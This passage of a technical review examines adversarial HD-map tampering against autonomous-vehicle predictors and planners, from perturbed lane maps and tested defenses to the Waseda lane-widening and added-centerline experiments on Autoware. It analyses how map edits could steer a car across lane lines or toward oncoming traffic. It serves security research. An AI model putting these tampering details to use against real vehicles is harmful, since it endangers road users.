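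Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, warn that a large displacement error does not directly imply a concrete consequence such as a collision. A forecast can be 3 meters off because the predicted car brakes a little later than the real one, which may be harmless, or because it turns into the wrong road. Zheng and colleagues show one example each of two serious kinds of error. In one, Trajectron++ correctly forecasts a left turn with the true map but gets the direction of the turn completely wrong with the altered one. In the other, PGP forecasts a lane shift for a car that stays in its lane. Zheng and colleagues do not count how often such errors occur.

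### Would the altered map still look like a road?

Zheng and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, meaning only that the changes stay within the bound. For the point maps, the bound applies to each coordinate separately, so neighboring points can move independently.

If a centerline has points 2 meters apart, the bound allows one point to move a meter to the left and the next a meter to the right, so the line between them runs at 45 degrees to the lane. The white-box method makes such shifts likely because it moves each coordinate in whichever direction raises the error, regardless of its neighbors. The result would resemble the jagged bad example in Autoware's guideline for map makers.

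A mismatch between positions and directions may be a second sign that a map has been altered. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals* (2021), which introduced PGP, describes how the model cuts long centerlines into short snippets and stores each as a sequence of poses (positions with directions). The attack changes only the positions, so the stored direction at a point may no longer match the line through that point.

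An experiment with LaPred gives indirect evidence that the jaggedness matters. LaPred's map reader begins with a layer that blends each point with its neighbors. When the team removed this layer and retrained the model, the attack raised the average error by 108% instead of 55%, and the final error by 163% instead of 92%. Because blending reduces the differences between neighboring points, a good part of the attack's effect probably comes from those differences.

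Researchers who alter vehicle tracks have been stricter about keeping their changes realistic. *SA-Attack* (2024) also limits changes to 1 meter, on the grounds that a car in the middle of its lane can deviate by about that much without changing lanes. It then rebuilds the altered track with a model of continuous curvature, so that a real car could drive it. A similar rule for maps would require an altered lane to have a shape that a real lane could have.

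Slight gray values are easy to filter out of a map image that should contain only zeros and ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tried flipping whole pixels. If a vehicle draws its map image from a vector map, editing the map file wouldn't produce gray values at all.

A careful attacker would probably choose a change that is both small and plausible, such as a smooth shift of half a meter along a whole street, but neither study tested one. The 2021 bends look like roads but move the lane by many meters, and the 2023 changes stay within about a meter but may not look like a road.

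### Two defenses and their results

Zheng and colleagues tested one defense for each kind of map, on ten scenarios from the dataset. For image maps, a standard filter erases specks narrower than three pixels and fills gaps of the same size before the map is passed to the predictor. This hardly affects real map features because most are larger. For point maps, a smoother averages each lane along its length, an idea that came from the LaPred experiment.

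| Predictor | Final error, true map | Altered map | Altered map with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.64 m | 5.02 m | 2.75 m |
| AgentFormer | 5.13 m | 9.31 m | 5.27 m |
| PGP | 1.23 m | 3.05 m | 2.36 m |
| LaPred | 2.04 m | 3.93 m | 3.28 m |

When the attack slightly changes all pixels, the image filter keeps errors less than 5% above normal. The paper states that the filter also removes the other kinds of change, but a solid patch five pixels wide should in principle survive a filter for specks narrower than three pixels.

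The smoother helps much less, reducing the effect of the attack by 25% by the paper's count. PGP's final error is still 92% higher than with the true map. LaPred's average error was unexpectedly lower with the altered and smoothed map (1.01 meters) than with the true map (1.10 meters). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that smoothing does not affect forecasts from unaltered maps, though with only ten scenarios the difference may be chance.

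The team reports no test against an attacker who knows about the defense. Such an attacker could look for changes that the filter would not remove. For the smoother, these would be gradual changes that move neighboring points together, which would also look more like a real road.

### Results since 2023

Later work has mostly used the 2021 test, which researchers now call the scene-attack benchmark. Several teams have nearly solved it by defining the predicted trajectory relative to the lane.

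Hallgarten and colleagues use Frenet coordinates, which describe a position by its distance along a lane's centerline and its offset from that line. Every lane is straight in these coordinates, even if it bends on the ground, so a network that tends to predict straight paths now predicts paths that follow the curve. On double turns, the probability of off-road paths fell from 63.9% to 3.5% for LaneGCN and from 67.1% to 3.7% for MultiPath++. Accuracy on the original roads dropped slightly, with LaneGCN's average error rising from 0.65 to 0.74 meters.

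The best result so far comes from Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*. Their method first uses the HD map to collect the left and right boundaries of every direction the car may legally take. At each point along the way, the network then chooses a weighted average of the left and right boundaries, so the path has to lie between them. A final step turns this path into a trajectory that stays within fixed limits on acceleration and steering.

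They applied the three kinds of bend, at 18 strengths each, to 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, the successor to the earlier dataset. Predictions from HPTR, the network they built on, left the road in 66.0% of cases. Boundary guidance reduced this to 1.0%, and the remaining failures came from small errors in smoothing the boundaries. It also raised the average error on ordinary roads from 0.88 to 0.95 meters. HPTR's 66% equals the figure for LaneGCN in 2021, but the two are hard to compare because the scenes differ and HPTR's forecasts are twice as long. The result does show that newer networks did not solve the problem by themselves.

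The 1.0% follows almost directly from the design, which requires the predicted path to lie between the mapped boundaries. The same requirement makes the design weak under tampering, because the path will also stay between false boundaries. Of the predictors described here, this one would probably follow a tampered lane most closely, although Abouelazm and colleagues did not test that.

A less invasive approach changes the training loss and leaves the network itself unchanged. Training usually corrects only the best of a network's several forecasts. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) adds loss terms that apply to all of them. One grows with a forecast's distance from the road, another penalizes driving against the lane direction, and a third rewards variety among the forecasts that stay on the road. The table gives the paper's off-road measure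 on bent roads, which reflects how far the forecasts stray and is therefore not comparable with the percentages above.

| Predictor and dataset | Usual training | With off-road penalty | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBots, nuScenes | 4.69 | 3.34 | 3.09 |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 8.89 | 7.41 | 6.93 |
| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 4.16 | 1.69 | 3.53 |

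Rahimi and Alahi report an average reduction of 37%, which matches the average of the better result in each row. With all three penalties together, the average reduction is 26%. In every row, even the best version strays further on bent roads than the ordinary version does on unaltered ones.

Researchers have also used the bends to test traffic simulation, where a network generates the movements of all the cars in a scene so that developers can test a planner against them. *Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) generates traffic from only the map and the cars' starting positions, without past motion. A version that used only the map often sent cars straight ahead where the road curved. This is further evidence that reliance on past motion does not fully explain such errors, since the network had no past motion to rely on. The team attributes the errors to the simplified form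 in which the network stores paths.

When the network was given a set of sample paths along the lanes, its predicted paths on bent roads ended on average 1.52 meters from the nearest lane center. The distance was 1.90 meters without the samples and 2.48 meters for an older type of model. The off-road rates barely differed, at 5.4% with the samples, 5.5% without them and 5.0% for the older model. The older model had the lowest rate because it predicted that most cars would hardly move from where they started, and so would stay on the road, which shows that a forecast can have a low off-road rate and still be useless.

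Testing a predictor on a different dataset can expose it to unfamiliar maps without altering any. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares the maps in Argoverse 2 with those in Waymo's public dataset and finds clear differences in lane geometry, which come from differences in how the maps were made. Developers usually tune and test a predictor on one dataset at a time, so its score mainly shows how well it does on maps made the same way as those it was tuned on.

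## Planners' dependence on the map: studies from 2023 on

The tests on trajectory prediction evaluated only the forecasts. Whether a map error affects steering depends on the planner. PDM-Closed, a widely used planner introduced in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), takes its entire lateral path from the map. Combined with a learned forecaster, it outperformed the entries from 24 other teams in that year's nuPlan planning challenge.

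nuPlan is a public dataset and simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In its closed-loop tests, the planner drives the vehicle for 15 seconds through a recorded scene. Other cars either repeat their recorded movements (the non-reactive version) or follow a simple rule that makes them brake for the vehicle ahead (the reactive version). The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, distance in time from a collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. It drops, usually to zero, if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against the traffic or hardly moves. The simulator gives every planner an error-free HD map, exact positions and perfect detection of other road users.

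### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

PDM-Closed works in six steps:

1. The nuPlan map stores lanes as short pieces of centerline with their connections. A graph search finds a chain of pieces along the route, and the planner takes their centerlines as its line.
2. The planner forecasts other road users for 8 seconds by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit) with three lines: the centerline and parallel lines 1 meter to its left and right. Each proposal covers 4 seconds.
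4. It simulates each proposal with a steering controller and a simple model of the vehicle, since a real car would not track the line exactly.
5. It scores the simulated drives with rules very similar to nuPlan's own and picks the best.
6. If even the best one would lead to a collision within 2 seconds, it brakes hard.

The speed along each line comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research published in 2000:

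acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. a limits the acceleration, and δ sets how early it tapers off. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term equals 1 and the car slows down.

This formula does not control steering. The vehicle's sideways position comes from the mapped centerline or a line 1 meter to either side of it. If someone shifted the map's lane 1.5 meters to the left, these three lines would run 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 meters left of the true lane center. nuPlan's test vehicle is 2.3 meters wide, so in a 3.5-meter lane it has 0.6 meters to spare on each side. On the middle line it would stick out 0.9 meters into the next lane. The right-hand line would keep it in its lane,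 but on an empty road the planner's scoring gives that line no advantage. The scoring checks the drivable area and the direction of travel, but takes both from the map. It might catch a false centerline between correct boundaries, but not a lane whose boundaries have moved too. These effects are inferred from the planner's design, as Dauner and colleagues did not test PDM-Closed on an altered map.

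Removing the sideways offsets lowered PDM-Closed's reactive score only from 92 to 89, while removing the choice of speeds lowered it to 88 and removing the forecast of other road users lowered it to 86. The offsets matter more when something blocks the lane. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) added parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed scored only 42 on these 80 scenes, though no other existing planner did better. It scored 74 where it had to edge around a parked car, largely because of the offsets, and 0 at accident sites, where it stopped behind the wreck. The planner can therefore stop for an obstacle that the sensors detect, but it cannot move more than a meter from the mapped line to get around it.

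### Planning without the centerline

Dauner and colleagues also measured how much the centerline contributes to a learned planner. PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives the centerline for the next 120 meters and the vehicle's own motion over the past 2 seconds, but no information about other vehicles. It outputs a path for the next 8 seconds, and nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely this path matches the human driver's.

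| Input to PDM-Open | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score (reactive) |
|---|---|---|
| Current motion only | 69 | 51 |
| Current and past motion | 72 | 38 |
| Current motion and centerline | 85 | 54 |
| Current and past motion and centerline | 86 | 54 |

Removing the centerline cut the network's open-loop score from 86 to 72. With the centerline, the network beat larger ones that also took the surrounding lanes and traffic as input, the best of which scored 83. The network needs only the rough course of the lane. Centerline points every 10 meters worked as well as points every meter, and a 30-meter centerline still gave a score of 84.

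The 14 points measure the benefit of a true centerline, which is not quite the same as the harm from a false one. The version without a centerline was trained to plan without one. A network trained only on correct centerlines has not learned to discount false ones, so a false one could well push its score below 72. The open-loop score is also a poor measure of driving ability. In closed-loop tests, PDM-Open scored only 54 even with the centerline, because its small errors accumulated until the vehicle sometimes left the road.

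### Closed-loop scores in 2025 and 2026

Rule-based planners that follow centerlines still lead on ordinary roads. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (March 2026) compared planners in reactive traffic on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes.

| Planner | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 |
| RAD | Rules | 92.3 |
| FlowPlanner | Learned | 83.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 |
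| PLUTO | Learned | 80.0 |
| LAD | Learned, with a language model | 78.4 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 77.1 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Hybrid | 92.9 |

The 9-point gap applies to planners that learn by imitating human drivers. The comparison leaves out the planner from *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which learned by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for completing the route. That planner scored 90.6 on the same scenes, less than 2 points behind PDM-Closed.

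*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) suggests that the mapped route explains much of the rule-based planners' success. It reports a score of 90.0 in non-reactive traffic for a textbook method that samples possible trajectories along that route, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed. All but one of the methods tested did worse when they searched for their own paths instead of using the mapped route, because the searched paths cut corners through the oncoming lane. This gives developers a good reason to make a planner follow the map closely.

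All these nuPlan scores are based on a correct map, so planners lose no points for relying on it. A lower score also doesn't indicate less dependence on the map, because the learned planners use its lane data too.

RAD relaxes restrictions that Ghosh and colleagues point out in PDM-Closed, which searches for the centerline it follows only once, at the start of a run, and cannot change lanes. RAD repeats the search at every step, adds the centerlines of neighboring lanes, and includes a stock of typical paths from human driving. These changes raised the score on Hallgarten and colleagues' rare scenes from 42 to 72. They would probably help less against a false map, because repeating the search returns the same false lane. The human paths don't come from the map, but RAD still scores them by the map's drivable area and lane directions, and relaxes those two rules only when something blocks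 the way.

### Small errors that cause collisions

Since nuPlan's planners normally receive perfect input, their scores don't show how much error they tolerate. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, includes one test that added random noise to the positions and sizes of detected road users. The noise matched the typical difference between live detections and those refined by later processing. The closed-loop score of UrbanDriver, a learned planner, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

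Errors chosen to make a planner fail are far more harmful. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for the most accurate input that would still make a planner crash. They altered the data on detected vehicles, not the map. They tested two planners in the CARLA driving simulator, one that optimizes its path and one that follows a given path using the Intelligent Driver Model.

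The search starts by hiding one vehicle from the planner completely. If this causes a collision, the search shortens the hidden period to the minimum that still causes one. It then gradually restores the missing detections, with small errors in position and direction, and keeps each change that improves the accuracy score and still ends in a collision. The table gives results for the version of the search that penalizes long detection gaps most heavily. A detection score of 1 means perfect detection.

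| Planner and task | Missed / correct detections | Average position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower, behind a car at constant speed | 63 / 410 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Path follower, behind a car that overtakes | 35 / 674 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Optimizer, overtaking | 2 / 339 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Optimizer, right turn | 6 / 807 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Optimizer, left turn | 1 / 383 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

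In the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors of about 12 centimeters were enough to cause a collision. Most of the harmful inputs scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real data. In the simplest task, where the path follower only had to adjust its speed to the car in front, it took larger errors to cause a collision. False vehicles can affect only such a planner's speed, because its steering comes from the path.

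### Isolated failures: chance and intent

Sadeghi and colleagues then tested how exact the errors had to be to cause a collision by randomly removing or restoring detections and adding noise to the positions. As these changes grew, the share of runs that still ended in a collision fell quickly, while the detection score fell more slowly. The harmful inputs are therefore isolated among inputs of similar accuracy that the planner handles safely.

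Random errors rarely produce a harmful input, because such inputs are isolated. The team had tuned the system until 100 random samples of realistic errors caused no collision in any task. This is weak evidence of safety, because even without the tuning, 100 samples without a collision would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate the combined probability of all the harmful inputs, so nobody can show that it is negligible. A fleet that makes millions of turns could encounter some of these inputs by accident.

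The isolation of harmful inputs gives much less protection against an attacker who searches for them, since a search can find in a few hundred trials what random sampling would miss. The attacker still has to deliver the input, which is difficult with detected vehicles because the attacker must control what the detector reports at exactly the right moments. Precise changes are easy to deliver through a map, since the file returns the same coordinates on every pass. However, the surrounding traffic is different each time, so a false map that works only with one arrangement of cars would rarely cause the same failure twice.

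A map error that moves the path doesn't need such precision to cause harm. In the PDM-Closed example above, a shift of 1.4 or 1.6 meters would put the vehicle over the lane line, as 1.5 meters does. If that holds in general, a harmful map error is much more likely than a harmful detection error to stay harmful when changed slightly, so accidental errors could cause harm as well as deliberate attacks. None of the studies in this section tested this.

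### A misled predictor and a sudden stop

A false map can also affect the planner through its forecasts of other cars. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) traced how one such error affected the plan. They perturbed the HD map, which the predictor receives as an overhead image. They used the predictors Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, whose errors under altered maps Zheng and colleagues had measured a year earlier.

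In the one scene tested with a planner, an autonomous vehicle follows a human-driven car at 17.6 meters per second (63 km/h). With the true map, Trajectron++ forecasts that the car in front will keep driving, and the planner maintains the autonomous vehicle's speed. With the altered map image, the forecast positions bunch together and their average error rises from 1.97 to 26.52 meters. The planner must keep the vehicle at least 15 meters from every forecast position, so it plans for the vehicle to stand still for three time steps before moving on. On a busy road, a car behind could hit the stopped vehicle.

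This shows how a bad forecast can lead to a bad plan, but it is poor evidence that map tampering could cause a bad plan. Gibson and colleagues altered the map image by 20 units per pixel. Pixel values span only 1 unit, so no real map image could contain the altered values, and a simple range check would reject them. The change they call undetectable was 0.025 units. It raised Trajectron++'s average error from 1.34 to 4.79 meters in one example, but they do not report what a planner would do with that forecast.

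The sudden stop is also partly due to the planner's simplicity. The planner limits how far the vehicle may move in each time step but not how hard it may brake, so it can plan an instant stop from 63 km/h, which no car could perform. A planner with realistic limits would presumably brake hard instead.

Changes to a vehicle's latest position and speed affected both predictors far more than changes to the map did, and setting the latest speed to zero produced the same stop.

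### A road edge as a soft guide

A test from November 2026 appears to support the opposite conclusion, since large errors in a predicted road edge hardly affected the result. *GuidedWAM* (Su, Schäfer and colleagues, 2027), a workshop paper, uses neural networks that learn to predict both the vehicle's path and the camera video that will follow, and that plan from camera images without a stored map. Su and colleagues left these networks unchanged and added a correction while each path was being generated. A separate network estimates the road edge from the cameras, and the correction pushes the path away from that edge.

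The push comes from a penalty for each corner of the vehicle at each point of the path:

penalty = max(0, φ + δ)

φ is the corner's distance from the road edge, with a minus sign inside the road, and δ is a safety margin. With a margin of 1.5 meters, a corner 2 meters inside the edge has φ = −2, which gives no penalty. At 1 meter inside, the penalty is 0.5. The method averages these values over the path and nudges the plan toward a lower total. The push is one influence among others, so the network can still produce a path that crosses the edge.

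Su and colleagues moved the estimated edge by up to a meter for one of the networks, SimWAM, and scored its plans on a set of difficult scenes.

| Road edge used for guidance | Moved inward | Moved outward |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 0.25 m | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| Shifted by 0.5 m | 39.7 | 39.6 |
| Shifted by 1 m | 39.8 | 39.3 |

The network scored 37.8 without guidance and 40.0 with guidance from the unshifted edge, so the edge added only 2.2 points. Moving the edge outward by a meter removed about a third of that gain.

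The margin also absorbs the shift. Moving the edge outward by 1 meter has the same effect as cutting the margin from 1.5 meters to 0.5, so the push still begins before the vehicle reaches the estimated edge. The estimate was already rough before the shift, with an average error of 1.2 meters close to the edge on a sample of the hardest scenes. The shifts were also uniform, and nobody searched for the most harmful false edge, such as one that runs across the lane.

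The same 1-meter error affects a planner that follows a line very differently from one that uses the road edges as a soft guide. If the mapped centerline moves by a meter, all of PDM-Closed's proposals move with it, however wide the road is. A soft guide with a 1.5-meter margin has no effect on a vehicle 2.3 meters wide in the middle of a road 7 meters wide, because the vehicle's corners are 2.35 meters from the edges. If the map places one edge a meter too far in, the corners on that side are 0.15 meters inside the margin and the guide pushes the vehicle slightly, while an edge placed a meter too far out causes no push.

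Su and colleagues also tried pulling the path toward the true centerline, taken from nuPlan's map. The pull acts in every scene once the path is more than half a meter from the line, and it raised the three networks' scores by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. They did not test a false centerline, which would probably do more harm than a false edge because the pull is almost always active.

The road-edge test is weak evidence about map tampering because the edge came from cameras and the scoring was not closed-loop, so errors could not build up as the vehicle drove. It does suggest that a bad guide does less harm when the planner can plan a reasonable path without it. However, a guide with so little influence also gives limited protection when it is correct. Su and colleagues compared the guide with a strict correction that moves the finished path until every corner of the vehicle is at least half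 a meter inside the true edge. The strict correction kept more plans on the road, but it sometimes moved the path by more than 2 meters, and a false edge could presumably move it just as far. Autoware's motion planner, which keeps the path inside the mapped drivable area, is closer to the strict correction.

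## The lane-widening test of August 2025

PDM-Closed's design implies that a car steering by the mapped line will move sideways when the line does, but its developers did not test this. Sato and colleagues at Waseda University in Tokyo tested it on Autoware. They widened one lane in a stored HD map, loaded the map into the complete driving software, and measured how far a simulated car strayed from its normal path. The car strayed further as they widened the lane, and at the largest width it stopped before reaching its destination. They presented the results in August 2025 at a symposium on vehicle security in Seattle.

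### Which map features affect which functions

Before the experiment, the team listed the parts of a map that an attacker could change, and the functions each change would disturb.

| Altered feature | Map layer | Functions affected | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane added, deleted or reshaped | Geometric, road connectivity | Mission planner, localization | Vehicle forced into the wrong lane |
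| Centerline changed | Geometric, road connectivity | Mission planner, localization | Vehicle leaves its lane, unsafe maneuvers |
| Speed limit or curvature changed | Semantic | Behavior planner | Unsafe acceleration or braking |
| Lane direction or ID changed | Semantic | Mission planner | Wrong route |
| Traffic sign moved | Geometric | Localization | Misleading navigation |
| Traffic sign added, deleted or reworded | Semantic | Perception | Traffic rules misread |
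| False traffic information | Real-time | Behavior planner, motion planner | Route into congestion or hazards |
| Point cloud altered | Base | Localization, behavior planner | Less accurate position |

The team derived these effects from the role each feature plays in driving software, and its experiment covers only the first two rows. Those rows also describe Autoware poorly, because the mission planner's route contains no lane shapes. Reshaping a lane that stays connected to its neighbors should therefore affect only the levels below the mission planner. The experiment is consistent with this, since the car still drove through the altered lane but on a different line.

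### One lanelet in Nishi-Shinjuku

The test used an open-source vector map of Nishi-Shinjuku, a business district in Tokyo. Autoware drove the car in AWSIM, a simulator built on the Unity game engine. The team picked a lanelet at an intersection, 57 meters long and about 3.0 meters wide. With Vector Map Builder, TIER IV's map editor, they made four altered versions in which the lanelet was 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0 meters wide. The car started just before the lanelet, and its destination was beyond the intersection.

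The team first compared the planned paths with the plan on the true map. They then had the car drive each version three times in a closed-loop test and averaged the results.

The simulated car was a 2015 Lexus RX450h, which is 1.895 meters wide. In the middle of a 3.0-meter lane it has this much room on each side:

(3.0 − 1.895) / 2 = 0.55 m

The team set 0.5 meters as the largest acceptable deviation, just under this margin.

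The edit breaks a rule in *Category lane*, an Autoware guideline for map makers, which requires the left and right lines of a lanelet to follow the boundary lines of the road. A widened lanelet no longer does so on at least one side. The same guideline requires a lanelet that touches the opposing lane to share its line with that lane, so an attacker who moves the shared line widens one lane and narrows the other by the same amount, without leaving a gap or overlap between them.

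### Measuring the gap between two paths

To compare a path on the altered map with one on the true map, the team used the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how far apart two curves are. A common way to picture it is a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other. Both may speed up, slow down or pause, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them get from start to finish. As a formula:

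d_F(P, Q) = inf_{α, β} max_{t ∈ [0, 1]} ‖P(α(t)) − Q(β(t))‖

P and Q are the two paths, and t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end. The functions α and β set how far along each path the two walkers are at time t. For any choice of α and β, the maximum is the widest gap between the walkers. The infimum ("inf") is the smallest that this widest gap can be across all choices of α and β.

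Two straight, parallel paths that start and end level with each other and lie 0.5 meters apart have a Fréchet distance of 0.5 meters. If two paths coincide except where one bulges out by a meter, the distance is about 1 meter, because the measure reflects the largest deviation, not the average. It also ignores speed. A car that follows the correct path at half the usual speed has a Fréchet distance of zero, but the displacement errors used in trajectory prediction would be large because the car falls far behind.

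The measure doesn't work well for a car that stops early. It can't be smaller than the distance between the endpoints of the two paths, so a car that stops 20 meters short gets a distance of at least 20 meters, however well it kept to the line. This is probably why the team gives no driven distance for the one width at which the car stopped.

Besides the Fréchet distance, the team measured how far the planned path deviated at five places: the two ends of the lanelet, two pedestrian crosswalks, and a point inside the intersection.

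### How far the car moved

The planned and driven deviation columns give the Fréchet distances that Sato and colleagues report, rounded to the nearest centimeter. The other columns are calculated from an original width of exactly 3.0 meters.

| Mapped width | Half of the widening | Planned deviation | Planned deviation minus half the widening | Driven deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.52 m | 0.27 m | 0.60 m |
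| 4.0 m | 0.50 m | 0.76 m | 0.26 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 0.75 m | 1.03 m | 0.28 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.00 m | 1.27 m | 0.27 m | None (stopped early) |

Each extra half meter of width moved the planned path by about a quarter of a meter. Autoware's default path follows the midpoints between the lane boundaries, so this shift is expected if only one boundary moves. Moving both boundaries outward equally would have left the midline in place. The paper's text does not state which boundary moved, but the numbers fit a one-sided change.

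The car's actual path deviated 6 to 8 centimeters more than the plan did, so the steering did not correct for the false plan. The extra deviation is not necessarily steering error, because the team compared plans with the original plan and drives with the original drive. It is also smaller than Autoware's typical position error of about 10 centimeters. The paper reports no spread for the three runs, so the difference may be noise.

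The planned deviation increased linearly with the widening, but about 0.27 meters of it was present at every width. Widening the lane four times as much (2.0 instead of 0.5 meters) therefore multiplied the deviation by only 2.4, although Sato and colleagues describe the shift as proportional to the widening.

### The unexplained 27 centimeters

The constant determines the smallest edit that would push the car out of its lane. The next table shows how far the car, with a side margin of 0.55 meters, would stick out of the true lane, assuming that it would otherwise drive in the middle and that the whole deviation is sideways.

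| Mapped width | Using the planned deviation | Using the driven deviation | Using only half the widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | Inside by 0.03 m | Out by 0.05 m | Inside by 0.30 m |
| 4.0 m | Out by 0.21 m | Out by 0.29 m | Inside by 0.05 m |
| 4.5 m | Out by 0.48 m | Out by 0.54 m | Out by 0.20 m |
| 5.0 m | Out by 0.72 m | None | Out by 0.45 m |

If the constant is a real sideways shift, widening the lane by half a meter is enough to bring the car to the lane's edge. If it comes from the way the paths were measured, an attacker would need to widen the lane by more than 1.1 meters, or over a third of its width. The paper's conclusion that "minimal modifications" can make a vehicle leave its lane is much stronger in the first case.

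A baseline comparison would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. The team could have planned and driven the unaltered route twice and calculated the Fréchet distance between the two results. A distance near 0.27 meters would mean that the constant is unrelated to the tampering, while a distance near zero would mean that the altered map causes it.

Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably not add the same amount, within about 2 centimeters, at all four widths. A mismatch along the road, for example because one recording starts slightly later than the other, does not fit either, because offsets along and across the road combine by Pythagoras' theorem rather than by simple addition. A lengthwise offset of 0.46 meters would produce the 0.52 meters measured at the smallest widening, but only 1.10 meters at the largest, where the measured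 value is 1.27 meters.

The original lane may have been narrower than 3.0 meters somewhere, since the paper gives its width only as approximately 3.0 meters. If it was 2.45 meters wide there, half the widening would match all four planned deviations to within about 2 centimeters. A single narrow spot could be enough, because the Fréchet distance reflects the largest gap between the paths. But the car would have had a margin of only 0.28 meters at that spot.

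Another possibility is that the normal path did not follow the middle of the lane. By default, Autoware adjusts the path while driving to keep the whole vehicle inside the drivable area. In a narrow lane at an intersection, this could push the path off the midline, and a wider lane would make the adjustment unnecessary. The planned path would then shift by a fixed amount as soon as the lane became wide enough, in addition to moving by half the widening.

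The measurements at the five places suggest that the constant is not present everywhere. Sato and colleagues write that the planned deviation exceeded 0.5 meters when the lane was wider than 4.0 meters, which is the width at which half the widening equals 0.5 meters. But the Fréchet distance is already 0.52 meters at a width of 3.5 meters. These results are consistent if the path moved by half the widening at the five places and by more somewhere between them. The Fréchet distances would then describe the largest deviation on the route, and the car would have stayed in its lane at the five places until the widening exceeded about a meter.

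### The stop at 5.0 meters

With the lane at 5.0 meters, the car stopped before it reached its destination, which counts as a planner failure. Sato and colleagues attribute the stop to an unrealistic planned trajectory and suggest that abrupt changes in width can produce plans the vehicle can't drive. The planned deviation at this width, 1.27 meters, lies on the same straight line as the deviations at the other widths, so it didn't indicate that this plan would fail. The deviation is a Fréchet distance, which measures how far a path has moved but not whether a car can follow it.

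From this, the team concludes that an attacker who wants to steer a vehicle to a particular place must change the width gradually. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The team widened the same lanelet by different amounts, so the largest change was presumably also the steepest, and either its size or its steepness could have caused the stop. Separating the two would have required applying the same 2-meter widening over a short stretch and over a long one. The car also drove the other three versions to the end and moved by up to 1.10 meters, although the paper mentions no gradual transition in them, which counts against a strict reading of the conclusion.

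The stop may have had a different cause. Documentation on the package index of ROS, the Robot Operating System that Autoware runs on, describes a path generator that cuts the path short where one of its bounds crosses itself or the other bound. A boundary moved by 2 meters could fold over itself in a tight corner, and the car would then stop before the fold. The figure of 1.27 meters makes this less likely, since a shortened path would have had a much larger Fréchet distance from the original. But Autoware keeps planning as it drives, so the cut could have come later. The documentation also describes current software, and the paper does not state which version of Autoware the team used.

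A second paper from the same laboratory, *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025), reports a different gradual effect in the same simulator. Slowly moving false lidar points made the car misjudge its position by up to 23 meters. The attack affected localization and did not change the lane map, so the result is not evidence about lane widths.

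### The added centerline

In the second part of the experiment, the team extended the lanelet into the opposing lane and added a stored centerline to lead the car there. They made the line pass smoothly from one lanelet to the next so that the car would not stop abruptly. Sato and colleagues report that the car strictly followed the new line.

A centerline gives an attacker much more control than a boundary. To move the path by 1 meter using one boundary, the attacker has to widen the lane by 2 meters, the change that made the car stop. A stored centerline replaces the calculated midpoints, so moving it by 1 meter should move the path by 1 meter. The attacker can also give the centerline any shape, including one that is easy to drive. The path still has to stay inside the drivable area, which is probably why the team also extended the lane.

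The feature is meant to make the vehicle follow the stored line closely. Autoware's documentation notes that without the feature, nobody knows the exact shape of the path until the vehicle drives there. A stored line lets developers inspect the path in advance, and it lets the software skip a heavy and sometimes unstable calculation on the road. It also means that an attacker who draws the line knows beforehand where the car will go.

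Following the map closely gave good results in Bahari and colleagues' tests and on nuPlan, where the map was correct. In the Waseda simulation, the software also followed its map closely, but the map was false and the car steered toward oncoming traffic. A planner that follows its map less closely would have been less affected by the false line, but it would drive worse on the great majority of roads, where the map is right.

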